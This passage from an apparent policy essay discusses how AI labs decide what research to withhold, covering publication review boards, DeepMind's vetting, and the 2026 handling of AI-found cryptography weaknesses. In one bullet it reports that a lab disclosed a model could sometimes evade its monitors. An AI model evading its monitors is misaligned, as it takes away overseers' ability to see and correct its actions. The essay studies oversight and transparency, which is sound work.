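The board saw the papers after the teams had finished the work and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. An AI lab could avoid this problem by involving its reviewers at the start of a project. The board also recommended redaction before anyone had arranged how to share the redacted part. A lab could avoid that by agreeing in advance which evaluators will receive the unpublished material.

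In other ways an AI lab's board would be weaker than the biosecurity board, which did not work for the scientists it reviewed and whose advice other experts could criticise in public. Even that board could only advise. Wasil and colleagues note that some scientists have said they would have published a paper against its recommendation, and that American rules required reviews only for work funded by certain government agencies. A similar rule for AI would miss most frontier research, which companies pay for themselves.

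### Need-to-know rules and publication review

Conjecture, a London AI company, sorts information into secret, private and public levels. In 2023 Wasil and colleagues knew of no other major lab that had disclosed such a policy. Computer security teams use a similar system, the Traffic Light Protocol, when they exchange warnings. Recipients may not pass on information marked red. They may share amber information only with people who need it, green only with people they closely trust, and white with anyone. Under this system, the lab in the example could mark its testing program green and its training method red.

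Companies can adopt need-to-know rules for purely commercial reasons, so the rules do not show that a company is worried about safety. Apple has protected its products with code names and with confidentiality agreements that carry penalties of up to $50 million. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details about GPT-4, but it did not say which reason applied to which detail. Revealing the model's hardware, for example, would seem less dangerous than revealing its training method.

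Google DeepMind already had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects and papers when Wasil and colleagues wrote their review. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made publishing harder. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting, which they said was meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that some papers faced a six-month embargo and that researchers needed several approvals. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would release a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily under the new rules.

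DeepMind's process has reviewers, approvals and delays, like the one Wasil and colleagues recommend. But according to the scientists, the reviewers asked whether a paper would help competitors, not whether it would help cause a catastrophe. A lab can therefore have a review board that reduces none of the risks it is supposed to address.

### Cryptography in 2026

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic released findings about cryptography in three ways, depending on how dangerous they were. In July it published two attacks found by its Mythos model. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes the attacks, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. The second attack did not break the full version of AES.

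Anthropic was more careful with its results on lattice cryptography, the basis of several new standards designed to resist quantum computers. On 16 November it gave them to several outside cryptographers, who published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) two weeks later. They found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the main standards this way. They advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because the older systems are much easier for a quantum computer to break. The advice mattered because rumours had already spread. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague social media posts by employees and claims from researchers who said they had seen the results.

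Labs keep their most dangerous findings secret. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the government's post-quantum standards were unaffected. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that talks with the government had begun in the summer. Officials feared China might steal the work and asked the labs to pause it, though it is unclear whether all of them did.

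The safety case for withholding these methods is strong. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and organisations can do it without knowing how an attack works. But they need to know how urgent the change is, which is hard to judge from a partial warning. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a week of conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets before the joint statement.

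CIRG asks labs to reveal what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each. This would help organisations choose which systems to replace first, but listing those that withstood attack would also direct attackers towards the others. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that attacking cryptographic systems strengthens them. Her argument justifies looking for weaknesses but does not settle when to publish a working method.

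The reason for keeping the dates secret is less clear. A rival might learn from them how fast the labs' models are improving, but they would hardly help anyone break a code. Outsiders could also use them to check the companies' statement that they reported the weaknesses promptly.

### Telling safety from commercial secrecy

Companies that control the evidence about their own products have often abused that control. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall use the history of tobacco, drug and chemical companies to argue that AI developers may also have incentives to conceal or distort information about risks, or to avoid producing it. Ezell also helped write the 2023 review that recommends stricter information-sharing policies.

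Withholding a paper on a dangerous method keeps the method from criminals equally well whether the lab does it for safety or for profit, but the motive helps predict what the lab will do next. A lab that keeps secrets for profit will probably release a dangerous model when that becomes profitable, and it may hide a safety problem that would drive customers away.

Keeping a training method secret says little about motive, because the method is both valuable and dangerous. Outsiders can learn more from decisions where safety and profit point in different directions:

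- **Does the lab withhold things that would sell?** Anthropic gave up sales when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The decision also brought publicity, so it is good but imperfect evidence of concern for safety.
- **Does it publish safety findings that embarrass it?** OpenAI did so when it reported that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors. At DeepMind, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models. A poor score rarely helps an attacker, so this looks commercial.
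- **Does it share secrets with people who cannot compete with it?** Anthropic gave METR confidential data about its research, but refused to give a British parliamentary committee the full report.
- **Does the secrecy end when the danger does?** Once a rival has published an equivalent method, a lab that still withholds its own can no longer claim to be keeping it from criminals.
- **Can employees talk about risks?** A lab can forbid them to reveal training methods without stopping them from criticising its safety record. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced*, reports that DeepMind employees in London are frustrated by legally binding limits on what they may say about AI.

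DeepMind's scientists also said the company had held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. That could be responsible if DeepMind had told OpenAI privately and was waiting for a fix, but if it had told nobody, users of OpenAI's models stayed exposed. In August 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused the company of breaking its safety pledges by delaying a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. People were already relying on the model without that report.

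Labs can also show good faith by choosing the narrowest restriction that protects a real secret. In September Anthropic's chief executive said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared losing trade secrets. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators from working inside two labs at once. This would make it harder to carry secrets to a rival while leaving evaluators free to publish bad news.

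A lab's decision to publish an embarrassing finding is useful evidence of its priorities. Suppose a lab that cares mainly about safety publishes 80% of such findings, and one that cares mainly about profit publishes 20%. An observer who starts out thinking both kinds equally likely should be 80% confident that a lab cares mainly about safety after it publishes one such finding, and 94% confident after it publishes a second, if the decisions are independent. If both kinds of lab keep 95% of their training methods secret, another secret method should not change the observer's confidence.

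Outsiders do not know how many embarrassing findings a lab has withheld, so a lab that publishes two out of two looks the same as one that publishes two out of ten. Social scientists reduce this problem by registering a study before they collect the data, so that others can notice if the results never appear. A lab could do the same for its major safety tests by publishing a hash of each plan before running the test. After a fixed period, it would have to reveal the plan, along with the result or a reason for withholding it. An auditor would still need to check the lab's computing records, because the lab could run tests privately first and register only those it expected to pass.
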